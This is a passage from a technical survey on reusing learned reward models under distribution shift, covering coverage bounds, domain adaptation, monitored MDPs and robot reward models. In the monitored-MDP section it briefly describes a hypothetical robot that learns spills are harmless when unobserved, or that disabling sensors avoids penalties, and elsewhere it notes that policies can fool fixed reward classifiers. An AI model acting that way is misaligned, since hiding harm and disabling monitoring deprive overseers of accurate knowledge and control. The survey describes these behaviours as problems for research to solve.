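where $q_\theta$ is the model's prediction. For any one input, the inner average is smallest when the prediction matches the truth. A well-specified model has one parameter setting that achieves this for all inputs at once, so that setting minimises the outer average whatever $p$ is. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the argument in this form. In the binning example, a model with a separate score for each material learns +1 and −1 whether the labels contain 90% plastic or 30%.

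A misspecified model can't be right everywhere, so training reduces errors on common inputs even when that increases errors on rare ones. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a linear model fitted to a quadratic function. Suppose the true reward is $x^2$ and the model is linear. If nearly all the labels lie evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is about $x-\tfrac16$, which predicts about 1.8 at $x=2$, where the true reward is 4. If nearly all the inputs in the home lie evenly between 1 and 2, the best line there is about $3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$, which predicts about 3.8 at the same point. Importance weighting, which counts each label according to how much more common its input is in the home, moves the fit towards the second line.

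By the same reasoning, the team can check the model before deployment by comparing its weighted and unweighted fits. With plenty of labels, the two fits should nearly agree if the model is well specified, so a clear difference suggests misspecification.

A shift in inputs can increase the error of even a well-specified model. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that no algorithm beats ordinary training in this setting by more than a constant factor, and shows how the error depends on the labeled and new inputs. In the binning example with noisy labels and one score per material, the average squared error is proportional to the sum, over materials, of each material's share in the new condition divided by its share among the labels. For new laboratory items, that sum is 0.9/0.9 + 0.1/0.1 = 2. For the home,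 it is 0.3/0.9 + 0.7/0.1, or about 7.3, nearly all of it from glass. Reweighting isn't needed, but labeling more glass would greatly reduce the error in the home.

These papers disagree about how often a model is well specified in practice. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so large that they come close to being well specified. Ackermann and colleagues assume that a reward model never quite captures human judgment. Gogolashvili and colleagues add that even very flexible models can be misspecified, for example when the model is smooth but the true function has jumps.

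For preference labels, Ackermann and colleagues make the safer assumption, because hidden context can make the Bradley-Terry model predict preferences wrongly. Suppose there are three equal groups of raters. One ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the raters prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, but only one third prefer A to C. If nearly all the labeled pairs compare A with B or B with C, the model scores A about 0.7 above B and B about 0.7 above C, and so predicts that 80% of people would choose A over C. A larger network can't correct this, since no single score per option fits all three results. The error would show up if a policy began to produce many pairs like A and C, even though no rater had changed their mind.

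### Matching the remedy to the change

Several of these changes often occur together, and a team may need more than one of the remedies below.

| What has changed | How a team can find out | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only, with a well-specified model and full overlap | A classifier separates the two sets, and weighted and unweighted fits agree | Reuse the reward model, and label more of the inputs that were rare in the laboratory |
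| Inputs only, with a misspecified model | A classifier separates the two sets, and weighted and unweighted fits differ | Reweight the labels or use a more flexible model |
| Inputs that the labels never included | Some inputs in the new condition have no counterpart among the labels | Label those inputs, or keep the policy away from them |
| Dynamics | A model trained on laboratory data predicts next states badly in familiar situations | Keep a reward model that takes outcomes as inputs, and retrain the policy |
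| Sensors or viewpoint | Images differ, or movements don't match what the camera shows | Recalibrate the sensors, or train the reward model on features that both conditions share |
| The policy's own behaviour | Compare how likely the early and current policies are to produce the same output | Label fresh output, reweight the old labels or limit how far the policy drifts |
| Hidden context | Raters disagree systematically, or answer differently when asked about their circumstances | Record the missing variable, give it to the reward model and collect labels for each of its values |
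| The reward rule itself | Only new labels, or asking the people concerned | Collect labels in the new condition and retrain the reward model |

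## Checking that the labels cover the new conditions

Labeling more glass would help the waste-sorting robot because its laboratory labels already include some glass. Suppose the household also throws out batteries, which nobody in the laboratory scored. The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, so batteries lie outside the support of the labels. The reward model will still output a score for a battery, but that score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate from plastic and glass.

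*Overlap* is the degree to which the labeled data contain the inputs that occur in the new conditions. It is full when every input that can occur in the new conditions can also occur in the labeled data. Labels for other inputs are wasted but do no harm, such as labels for tins when the laboratory scored them but the home never throws any out. Full overlap can still be poor, because an input counts as covered even if it makes up only one label in a thousand.

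### How far a reward model's error can grow

Tang and colleagues derived a bound that takes poor overlap into account. They wrote it for language models, but the argument works for any reward model. Let $x$ be an input, $p$ the distribution of inputs among the labels, and $q$ the distribution that a given policy produces in the new conditions. The reward model predicts $\hat r(x)$, the true reward is $r^*(x)$, and the error is $e(x)=\hat r(x)-r^*(x)$. The team wants to know how far the policy's average predicted reward can be from its average true reward. That gap is the average error under $q$:

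$$\mathbb{E}_q[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_q[r^*]=\mathbb{E}_q[e]$$

The team has labels only from $p$, so the next step turns an average over $q$ into an average over $p$. Multiplying and dividing by $p(x)$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[e]=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,e(x)=\mathbb{E}_p[w\,e],\qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The ratio $w$ is the importance weight, which is how much more common an input is in the new conditions than among the labels. This step requires full overlap, since otherwise $p(x)$ is zero for some input that the policy meets. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then separates the weights from the errors:

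$$\big|\mathbb{E}_p[w\,e]\big|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[e^2]}$$

The second factor is the reward model's root mean squared error on the labeled distribution. The first depends only on the two distributions. The average of $w$ under $p$ is 1, because it equals the sum of $q(x)$ over all inputs. The chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is $\chi^2(q\|p)=\mathbb{E}_p[(w-1)^2]$, which therefore equals $\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]-1$. Substituting gives the bound:

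$$\big|\mathbb{E}_q[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_q[r^*]\big|\le C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[e^2]},\qquad C=\sqrt{1+\chi^2(q\|p)}$$

$C$ is the *coverage coefficient*. It equals 1 when the two distributions are the same and grows as the policy more often encounters inputs that are rare among the labels. $C$ depends on the policy, so a value computed before training doesn't apply to the trained policy.

### One label in a hundred

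Suppose the mug robot's reward runs from 0 to 1, and its reward model has a mean squared error of 0.01 on the laboratory's labels, or a root mean squared error of 0.1. Only 1% of the labeled images show a dimly lit room, but half of the robot's attempts in homes take place in the evening, in dim light. Treating "dim" and "bright" as the only two inputs,

$$C=\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{0.01}+\frac{0.5^2}{0.99}}=\sqrt{25.25}\approx 5.0$$

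The bound is $5.0\times0.1$, or about 0.50. If the reward model predicts an average of 0.9 in the homes, the team can conclude only that the true average is at least 0.4.

The bound is nearly exact here. Suppose the model is right about every bright image and wrong by one point about every dim one, so that it gives a 1 to mugs nowhere near the shelf. Its mean squared error on the labels is $0.01\times1^2=0.01$, as before, and its average error in the homes is $0.5\times1=0.50$. A model that is wrong by 0.1 on every image has the same mean squared error on the labels, but its average error in the homes is 0.1.

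| Dim images among the labels | $C$ | Bound on the average error in homes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 15.8 | 1.58 |
| 0% | does not exist | does not exist |

At 0.1% the bound is useless because it exceeds 1, and two averages between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than that. At 0% the weight for a dim image is undefined, because it would be 0.5 divided by zero. The team could still argue that the average error is at most about 0.55, since half of the attempts are in bright light and the error on the rest can't exceed 1. But that limit on the dim images comes only from the range of the reward, so it would hold even if the model's scores for them were random.

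A team that knows which condition it is worried about can do better than the bound by measuring the error on dim and bright images separately. This requires enough labeled dim images. If the team tests the model on 200 labeled images drawn at random, there is a 13% chance that none of them is dim, and the model that fails on every dim image would then get a perfect score.

Tang and colleagues point out a further difficulty with preference labels. The bound uses the mean squared error between the predicted and true rewards, but people's choices between pairs of responses usually don't reveal the true reward.

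### Prompt shift and policy shift

For a language model, the input is a prompt $x$ together with a response $y$, so the weight is a product of two ratios:

$$w(x,y)=\frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}\times\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The first ratio compares the prompts that users send with those in the labeled data. The second compares the current model's responses with the responses people judged, which came from earlier models. Tang and colleagues show that $C\le C_{\text{prompt}}\times C_{\text{pol}}$, where each factor is the root mean square of its own ratio and $C_{\text{pol}}$ is computed for the prompt that makes it largest.

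Suppose 10% of the labeled prompts are coding questions, compared with 40% of users' prompts. Then $C_{\text{prompt}}=\sqrt{0.4^2/0.1+0.6^2/0.9}\approx1.4$. Suppose also that training has raised the share of bulleted answers to coding questions from 5% to 50% and has not changed the answers to other questions. Then $C_{\text{pol}}\approx2.3$, and the product is about 3.2. The true coefficient is about 3.0, because the product applies the worst policy shift, the one on coding questions, to every prompt.

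Labeling more coding prompts reduces the first factor. For the second, Tang and colleagues recommend collecting preferences on responses closer to those the current policy produces, although they don't work out how many preferences are needed.

The policy factor can become very large for whole responses. For example, an answer might contain 200 independent choices between two equally good words, where the early model made each choice 50:50 and the current one makes it 60:40. Each choice multiplies $C^2$ by $0.6^2/0.5+0.4^2/0.5=1.04$, so $C$ is $\sqrt{1.04^{200}}$, or about 50. With a root mean squared error of 0.1, the bound is 5, which is too loose to be useful, even though a reader would hardly notice the change. The bound is this loose because it allows for reward errors that depend on the exact sequence of words. If the errors depend only on something coarser, such as length or format,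 the team can compute $C$ from the distribution of those features instead. The resulting $C$ is never larger and is often much smaller, but the team has to assume that it has found the right features.

### Why unlabeled data can't fill the gap

Suppose that no labeled image is dim, but the team has thousands of unlabeled dim images from homes. *Domain adaptation* trains a model on labeled data from one setting, the source, and unlabeled data from another, the target, so that it works on the target. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined what this requires. They considered three assumptions:

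- the source and target inputs are similar;
- some single classifier in the learner's repertoire has low error on both;
- each input has the same label distribution in both settings (the covariate shift assumption).

"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" (Ben-David et al., 2010) considers three assumptions. The first is covariate shift, the second is that the unlabeled source and target distributions are similar, and the third is that some hypothesis in the class has low error on both. The paper proves that covariate shift together with only one of the other two isn't enough to guarantee successful learning on the target. The result covers every algorithm that has no target labels.

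The dim images show what goes wrong when no labeled images resemble the unlabeled ones. One possible reward rule scores a mug by its position in any light, and another reverses those scores only in dim light. Both rules fit every label, because the labels all come from bright images. A flexible network can represent either rule, so whichever is true, some classifier is right in both settings. Covariate shift also holds, because each image has one correct score. The unlabeled images are the same under both rules, so they can't help the team choose.

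Inputs from two settings can look similar even when no single classifier works for both. Suppose the laboratory happened to place its mugs an even number of millimetres from the shelf's edge, the homes have them at odd distances, and the model can learn only a cutoff distance below which a mug counts as in place. No cutoff separates even distances from odd ones, so the model can't distinguish the two sets. Covariate shift holds automatically because no distance occurs in both. But the correct answers at odd distances in a home could still be the reverse of those at even distances in the laboratory.

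Nobody expects a household to work like that, but this expectation comes from a belief about mugs and shelves that isn't in the data. Ben David and colleagues call the covariate shift assumption "rather weak" for this reason. They also warn against relying on reweighting, because even when two tasks have identical training data, it can greatly improve the result in one and badly damage it in the other.

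When the inputs are similar and a good joint classifier exists, there is a guarantee. If $R_S(h)$ and $R_T(h)$ are the error rates of a classifier $h$ on the source and the target, then

$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}+\lambda$$

The middle term measures how well the learner's type of classifier could tell the two sets of inputs apart, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any one classifier achieves on both. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), an earlier bound used the total difference between the two distributions instead. For the labels with 1% dim images, that difference would be $2\times(0.50-0.01)=0.98$, so the earlier bound would be almost useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The newer measure is never larger, and a team can estimate it from unlabeled samples if the class of classifiers isn't too complex. However,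 $\lambda$ includes an error on the target, so without target labels the team can't measure it and has to assume it is small.

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even with strong assumptions, the total number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. It also describes settings in which most of those samples can be unlabeled and no more labels are needed than in ordinary learning. The robot's unscored practice in homes is therefore useful when the assumptions hold.

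### What an added assumption allows

Most extrapolation in robotics relies on assumptions that a team can state explicitly, such as smoothness. If the labeled mugs were up to 50 centimetres from the shelf and the reward changes by at most 0.01 per centimetre, the reward at 70 centimetres is within 0.2 of the reward at 50. This bound gets looser with distance, and it fails where the reward changes abruptly, such as at the point where the mug falls off the counter.

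Knowing the form of the reward function allows stronger conclusions. If the team knows that the reward is a straight-line function of distance, exact labels at two distances determine it at every distance. But an incorrect formula can fit all the labels and still be badly wrong beyond the labeled range, as with the line fitted to $x^2$ in the previous section.

The team may also believe that the reward depends only on features that both conditions share. If only the mug's position relative to the shelf matters, and the robot can extract that position from a dim image, then the dim image has the same features as some bright one and the labels cover it. The remaining risk is that the feature extractor may fail in the dark. The team can test it without reward labels by putting mugs in measured positions and turning off the lights.

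### Monitored MDPs

So far the labels have been a fixed collection. A robot can sometimes influence what it gets to see, for instance by carrying a mug to a room with a camera. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, built a formal model of this. A *monitored MDP*, or Mon-MDP, combines two decision processes. The environment is an ordinary MDP that produces a reward $r^e$ at every step. The monitor has its own states, such as whether the owner is at home, and its own actions, such as asking for feedback. It determines what the agent observes in place of $r^e$, which is either a number or the symbol $\perp$, meaning "unobservable". It may also have its own reward $r^m$, often a cost for using it. The agent tries to maximise

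$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,(r^e_t+r^m_t)\Big]$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The environment reward counts in full whether or not the agent observes it.

$\perp$ is different from a reward of zero. In the paper's example, a household robot spills water while its owner is out. If the robot recorded zero, it would learn that spilling is harmless when nobody is watching, or that disabling the sensors avoids penalties. In a Mon-MDP, the penalty for the spill is the same whether or not anyone sees it, so the robot gains nothing by hiding it. Parisi and colleagues considered treating the penalty as a delayed reward that arrives when the owner finds the wet floor. But then either the reward depends on the past or the state must track everything the owner might later find.

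### Solvable, unsolvable and hopeless cases

Two reward functions are indistinguishable if the agent could never tell them apart, however long it explored. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, classify problems by what this indistinguishability implies for the best policy.

A Mon-MDP is *solvable* if one policy is optimal for every reward function the agent cannot distinguish from the true one. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which the agent can push a button to turn monitoring on. While monitoring is on, the agent sees its rewards but receives a penalty. If every reward is visible this way, the agent can leave monitoring on until it has learned them all, then switch it off.

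A problem is *unsolvable* if no policy is optimal for every reward function consistent with what the agent can observe. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. Going left is best if the chest is there, and going up is best if it isn't. The agent can never see the result of going left, so no amount of exploration will show which is best.

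In the extreme case, called *hopeless*, every policy is optimal for some indistinguishable reward function. This happens when a robot never observes any reward. The snake example isn't hopeless, because going right is never the best choice.

Kazemipour and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a single reward that is never observable makes the problem unsolvable. Under the broader definition, such a problem can still be solvable. For example, if rewards can't exceed 1 and the agent has found an action that always earns 1, it can safely ignore an action whose reward it will never see. The broader definition is more useful for a team with incomplete labels, because the labels need to cover only the rewards that could change the best policy.

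For solvable problems, a simple method that keeps a table of estimated rewards and uses them when the true reward is hidden converges to an optimal policy. Mohammedalamen and Bowling list the conditions for this guarantee. The agent must be able to list every combination of environment and monitor states in a table and visit each one infinitely often. It must also have some chance of observing the reward of every action in every environment state, which is again the requirement of full overlap. Finally, the monitor must be truthful, meaning it shows either the true reward or nothing.

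### Assuming the worst about rewards that never appear

For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues replace each reward that the agent can never observe with the lowest possible value and look for the best policy under that assumption, which they call *minimax-optimal*. In the snake example, the agent assumes that going left leads to a snake, so it takes the gold. When every reward is observable, nothing is replaced, so the minimax-optimal policy is the optimal one.

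An agent that assumes the worst about everything it hasn't seen would never try anything new. Their algorithm therefore has two kinds of episode. In "observe" episodes, it seeks out rewards that it hasn't yet seen. In "optimize" episodes, it follows the best policy it can find, with the lowest value filled in for rewards it has never seen. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-optimal one on all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, that number is

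$$\frac{|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\,\rho}$$

Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of joint states and actions of the environment and monitor, $H$ is the length of the longest episode, and $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero probability of observing a reward. If the hardest reward to observe is observed one time in 20 instead of every time, the bound is 20 times larger. Kazemipour and colleagues showed in a simpler setting that this dependence on $\rho$ is essentially the best possible. $\rho$ excludes rewards that can never be observed, because the algorithm gives them the lowest value.

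One test of the algorithm used a small gridworld with a treasure worth 1, gold worth 0.1 and a snake worth −10. Some cells also gave a reward of −10, but the agent could never see that penalty. A button turned on monitoring, which subtracted 0.2 points per step. The algorithm learned to avoid the cells with the hidden penalty and reach the treasure, even when monitoring revealed rewards only 5% of the time, though it then took much longer. The best earlier method kept visiting those cells because it never corrected its random initial guesses about them. The new algorithm did better than that method on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about as well on the other five. Giving it a correct model of the monitor in advance reduced the steps it needed by about 30% on average.

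The gridworld test suits a pessimistic method because the hidden rewards were as bad as possible. If the cells with hidden rewards had contained a second treasure, the same policy would have missed it. If the agent can never observe any environment reward, the method assigns them all the same lowest value, so all policies look equally good apart from their monitoring penalties.

The algorithm also counts visits to each state, which limits it to problems whose states the agent can list. A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so a table would treat nearly every image in a new kitchen as unlabeled. Neural networks avoid this by giving similar images similar scores. Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that an agent with such a reward model could act almost optimally in some problems that are formally unsolvable. In others, including some of their plant-watering tests,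 the agent extended the reward to cases where the reward didn't apply.

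## Training a reward model on the labels and reusing it elsewhere

The simplest way to extend a reward is for the team to train a reward model on the labels, freeze it, and let the robot practise in the homes with the model's scores as its reward. Finn and colleagues used this approach as a baseline for their own method, which the next section describes. The labeled attempts should include bad ones, because the robot will make bad attempts in the homes too. If the labels record only whether an attempt succeeded, the team trains a classifier and uses its estimated probability of success as the reward.

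### Why a reward may transfer when a policy doesn't

This procedure can work because the goal can stay the same when the movements have to change, as with the simulated robot that faced a higher wall. A mug 5 centimetres from its place should get the same score on a high shelf as on a low one, and a reward model that scores it that way can guide the robot to the new movements.

This argument is about the reward rule, but the team reuses a network that only approximates it. *RoboScape-R* (2025) compares several rewards on a successful attempt in a new simulated scene. A rule computed from the simulator's physical state still worked, as did a reward from a world model, a network that had learned from a very large dataset to predict what happens next. A reward module that had never trained on the new scene gave meaningless values, although the goal was the same.

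VICE (2018), an early success classifier, learned from examples of the finished task. It kept learning during RL, treating the states the policy reached as failures, because a policy can learn to fool a fixed classifier. The procedure above loses this protection when the team freezes the network.

### A small reward model on pretrained vision features

An image network trained from scratch on one laboratory's pictures would learn little about other rooms, so teams now usually start from networks pretrained on large collections of images or text. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) combines a pretrained image network of 21 million parameters with a pretrained text encoder, freezes both, and trains only a small network on top. The combined model takes two camera images and a written goal and outputs a score, with no memory of earlier images.

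The labels came from 24 simulated tabletop tasks, such as opening a door or pulling a handle, for which the simulator computes the exact reward. Krack and colleagues recorded both random and expert behaviour so the data would include more than good attempts. After removing near-duplicates, they had 770 attempts with about 169,000 steps. They trained the reward model on pairs of steps with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the simulator's reward instead of a person's choice to decide which step was better. Only the order of the two rewards matters, so tasks with different reward scales can share one model.

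On new attempts at the training tasks, the model ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when their rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a normalised scale. It did worse when the difference was larger. An image from just before the gripper drops an object looks much like one from just after, but the rewards are far apart.

Rewording the written goal lowered the share of correctly ordered pairs by only 0.002. The model had trained on opening a drawer, and when Krack and colleagues tested it on closing one, the share fell from 0.93 to 0.51, about what guessing would give. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other, fell from 0.82 to 0.47.

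Krack and colleagues attribute the poor scores on random behaviour to the true reward for this task, which is almost always zero there, while the model's scores vary continuously. On expert attempts alone, tau fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, and they take the results as evidence that pretrained features are useful. That is fair for expert attempts, but a policy that learns from scratch begins with near-random behaviour, as they note, where the model's scores for the new task were poor.

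They also tested the transfer from simulation to hardware. They trained the model on a simulated copy of their laboratory, with a robot arm picking up a cube, and then recorded expert attempts on the real arm. Nothing measured the true reward on the real arm, so they only plotted the predicted scores and judged whether the curves looked sensible. This transfer matters most to a team with unlabeled conditions, but they did not quantify how well it worked. They could have done so by having people rank a few hundred pairs of real images.

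Krack and colleagues did train policies on the scores, but only in simulation and on eight of the training tasks. They kept the simulator's success signal as the main reward and added a bonus for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\phi(s')-\phi(s)$$

Here $\phi$ is the model's score and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. This bonus, called *potential shaping*, rewards the agent when the score rises and penalizes it when the score falls. The bonuses along an attempt largely cancel, so they can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. That guarantee requires $\phi$ to depend on the full state, and images may hide part of it. Most of the tasks needed either the simulator's detailed reward or this bonus, and none of the rewards was enough to solve the hardest task. The policies also received object positions directly, and neither those positions nor the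 success signal is available in a home.

### Reward models for many robots

Larger reward models learn from recordings of many robots, and most of these recordings have no measured reward. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses time as the label, so the target for frame $t$ of a successful demonstration with $T$ frames is $t/T$. The target is 0 if the instruction paired with the video is for a different task. To create failures, *ReWiND* plays part of a video backwards, so that a robot that has just grasped a cup appears to drop it, and the target falls accordingly. The training data are about 356,000 recordings from a public collection and five demonstrations of each of 20 simulated tasks.

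Time is an imperfect label. Krack and colleagues give an example in which an expert moves the arm away from a drawer before pushing it shut. A reward model trained on frame order would reward the robot for backing away.

*RoboReward* grades finished attempts from 1 to 5. Most public recordings show successes, so the team created artificial failures by rewriting the instructions so that the same movements would count as partial or complete failures, and by cutting some videos short. Training without these artificial failures raised the smaller model's average error from 0.85 to 1.45 grades over the whole benchmark, but barely changed it on the one subset whose training data contained real failures.

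*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot to predict progress, success, and which of two videos shows the better attempt. The comparisons let the model learn from failed attempts for which nobody could say how much progress the robot had made.

| Work | Familiar data | New data | Policies trained on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
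| Krack and colleagues | Kendall's tau of 0.82 with the true reward | 0.47 on one new task | Only on training tasks, in simulation |
| Zhang and colleagues | Correlation of 1.00 with time in successful videos | 0.79 on 17 new simulated tasks | On new tasks, in simulation and on a real robot |
| *RoboReward* (larger model) | All the test tasks were new | Average error of 0.67 grades, but 1.39 on one two-armed robot | On two new tasks with a real robot |
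| Liang and colleagues | Correlation of 0.92 with time in successful videos | 0.94 in new scenes, partly with new robots | On real robots, one of them absent from the training data |

Liang and colleagues' 0.92 and 0.94, which suggest that their model loses nothing in new scenes, measure only whether its scores rise steadily during successful videos. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that such a test can't distinguish progress from elapsed time. A version that Liang and colleagues trained on progress labels alone reached 0.93 in the new scenes, nearly the same as the full model, but its Kendall's tau for ranking failed, mediocre and successful attempts was 0.31, compared with 0.64 for the full model.

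Zhang and colleagues found an even larger gap when they trained the model without demonstrations from the test simulator. On successful videos of new tasks, the correlation hardly changed, from 0.79 to 0.77. But the correlation between the model's ranking of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts and the correct ranking fell from 0.82 to 0.18. Their good results on new tasks therefore depended on demonstrations of other tasks in the same surroundings. A team with no demonstrations from homes may get a ranking correlation closer to 0.18.

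*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested many of these models on 35 two-armed tasks, with separate tests for a new robot and for new lighting, clutter and backgrounds. In one test, a successful video played forwards and then backwards, so the score should rise and then fall. In another, the robot made a mistake and then ignored it, corrected it, or tried and failed to correct it. Among models given no task-specific examples, the best was Flora, which grades task completion. It scored 81 for tracking progress but only 16 for judging failures and recoveries. Liang and colleagues' model scored 53 and 5 on the same measures. The larger *RoboReward* model came close to the bottom overall, although the comparison puts it at a disadvantage because it was designed to grade whole attempts. Liu and colleagues report that the models' weaknesses persisted both with the new robot and with the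 new lighting, clutter and backgrounds.

### Training policies on the scores

These rankings matter because policies learn from them. In *RoboReward*'s simulated experiments, the accuracy of a reward model had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of policies trained on it. The team then trained a real arm on two tasks that were new to the reward model, starting from a pretrained policy:

| Task | Before training | Trained on model's scores | Trained on a person's scores |
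|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 50% | 75% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 80% | 90% |

On these two tasks, then, replacing the person with the model cost 25 and 10 percentage points.

Liang and colleagues compared their reward model with the smaller *RoboReward* model on a different arm. On a simple task, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes of practice with their model, compared with 55% with *RoboReward*. They ran 20 trials of each policy, so the gap is 17 successes against 11 and could be partly luck. They attribute it to *RoboReward* often giving its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, their model raised success from 20% to 70%, while *RoboReward* brought no improvement.

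In these experiments a person had to reset the scene, but the reward model decided when an attempt had succeeded. This is close to a true unlabeled condition. Liang and colleagues also trained policies from existing recordings on a small arm that was missing from their training data. Policies trained with their scores succeeded 2.4 times as often as the best alternative.

Zhang and colleagues had a person signal when an attempt succeeded, which ended the attempt and added a bonus to the reward. They needed a person because the range of the model's scores varied too much between new tasks for a fixed cutoff to detect success. In simulation, their pretrained policy almost never succeeded on eight new tasks, and practice with the success bonus alone didn't help. Adding the learned reward raised the success rate to 79%. On a two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success over five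 tasks from 12% to 68%, though two of the five were familiar. The learned reward made a large difference, but a team that copied the method would still need someone in each home to report successes.

A good reward may also fail to improve a bad starting policy. Zhang and colleagues found that practice didn't help when the pretrained policy confidently performed the wrong task, partly because their training method kept the policy close to its starting point.

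### Mapping a new scene onto a familiar one

All of these reward models have to score the new scene directly. GIFT instead translates the new scene into objects from the training data and applies the old reward unchanged. Amin and colleagues designed it to address two separate failures.

A learned reward can fail in two ways. The first is *misspecification*, as with the mug on the shelf beside the window. For example, if a person always carries a coffee cup well away from a laptop, the robot may learn to avoid laptops when the person was concerned about liquids near electronics. The second is *misgeneralisation* on novel inputs, as with the waste-sorting robot and batteries. A reward learned from packing a paintbrush may give an arbitrary score to packing moulding clay.

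GIFT works in four steps:

1. A language model receives a few of the person's demonstrations alongside ordinary movements in the same scenes, such as the shortest path. Both are in the form of named measurements, such as the distance from the cup to the laptop. The language model describes the intent that explains the difference, for example "pack art supplies".
2. It turns the intent into a question about objects, such as whether something is an art supply.
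3. For each object in a new scene, it picks the training object that plays the same role, or else marks the object as a distractor. Moulding clay becomes a paintbrush and a toothbrush becomes a distractor. Continuous quantities, such as the position of the arm, stay as they are.
4. The old reward scores the translated trajectory.

The method scores a new trajectory $\xi'$ by translating it with $f_{\hat\omega}$, where $\hat\omega$ is the inferred intent, and applying the trained reward $R_\theta$ to the result, so $\tilde R_\theta(\xi'\mid\hat\omega)=R_\theta(f_{\hat\omega}(\xi'))$. The reward is a weighted sum of features, which Amin and colleagues fitted to demonstrations with inverse RL. It stays fixed after training, so any error in its scores for paintbrushes will carry over to clay.

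Amin and colleagues give a bound on the error that the translation introduces. Let $\mathcal K$ be the similarity of two states under the intent, from 0 to 1. If the reward of two states differs by at most $L(1-\mathcal K)$, then

$$\big|\tilde R_\theta(\xi'\mid\hat\omega)-R_\theta(\xi')\big|\le L\sum_t\big(1-\mathcal K(f_{\hat\omega}(s'_t),s'_t\mid\hat\omega)\big)$$

When every new state has a close match, the bound shows only that the new score is close to the old reward's direct score for the new trajectory, which is the score GIFT was meant to replace. The bound doesn't involve the person's true reward. The implementation also uses only similarities of 0 and 1, so Amin and colleagues offer the bound mainly as intuition.

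GIFT was tested in simulation on four tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping a spill, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer. The test objects, from a pool of more than 50, were all new. The alternative methods matched objects by the similarity of their images (using DINO features), by the similarity of their descriptions (using the language network BERT), or by asking GIFT's language model to match them without the inferred intent. The methods were compared on how often they gave the higher score to the trajectory that the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next-best method by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% on the other two.

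Much of the gap comes from objects that the alternative methods misjudged. Image features placed a broomstick close to a paintbrush, and descriptions did the same for a toothbrush, while clay and a drawing tablet came out as unrelated. Amin and colleagues even tuned the image and text methods' cutoffs on the test answers. This reduced some errors but increased others, because no cutoff can include the clay and exclude the toothbrush when the measure puts the toothbrush nearer. The language model without the intent often missed objects that belonged.

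Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on a real robot arm with two of the tasks, comparing its scores for sets of four movements, each with a different unseen object. GIFT gave higher scores to packing the clay and storing the phone, as the person would have. The robot was choosing among prepared movements, so the test doesn't show whether a policy trained on these scores would learn the task or exploit them.

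Amin and colleagues list further limits. The language model may describe the intent too broadly or too narrowly, and GIFT doesn't yet abstain when uncertain. The experiments supplied the names of the objects, but a robot in a kitchen would have to recognise the objects itself and locate them, because the reward's distance features depend on their positions. The method assumes that the person's intent stays the same. If a household wants the bag packed for swimming instead, matching new objects to paintbrushes doesn't help, and the robot needs new demonstrations.

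## Inferring the reward from the agent's own successful runs

When a team freezes its reward model before the robot starts practising in people's homes, the practice can improve the policy but can't correct the reward. Finn and colleagues designed *semi-supervised skill generalization* (S3G) to improve both from unlabeled experience. The agent first learns the task in the labeled settings, using the true reward. S3G then treats the agent's own runs there as demonstrations and applies inverse RL to them while the agent practises in the unlabeled settings.

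The mug robot, for example, would learn in the laboratory to put mugs on the shelf, and the team would record its runs. S3G then looks for a reward that makes the laboratory runs better than what the robot currently does in the homes, trains the robot on that reward, and then updates the reward again. In full, the procedure is:

1. Train a policy $\pi_{RL}$ in the labeled settings $L$ on the true reward, with a bonus for keeping its actions varied.
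2. Run this policy in $L$ and record the runs as demonstrations. Copy them into a second collection, the samples.
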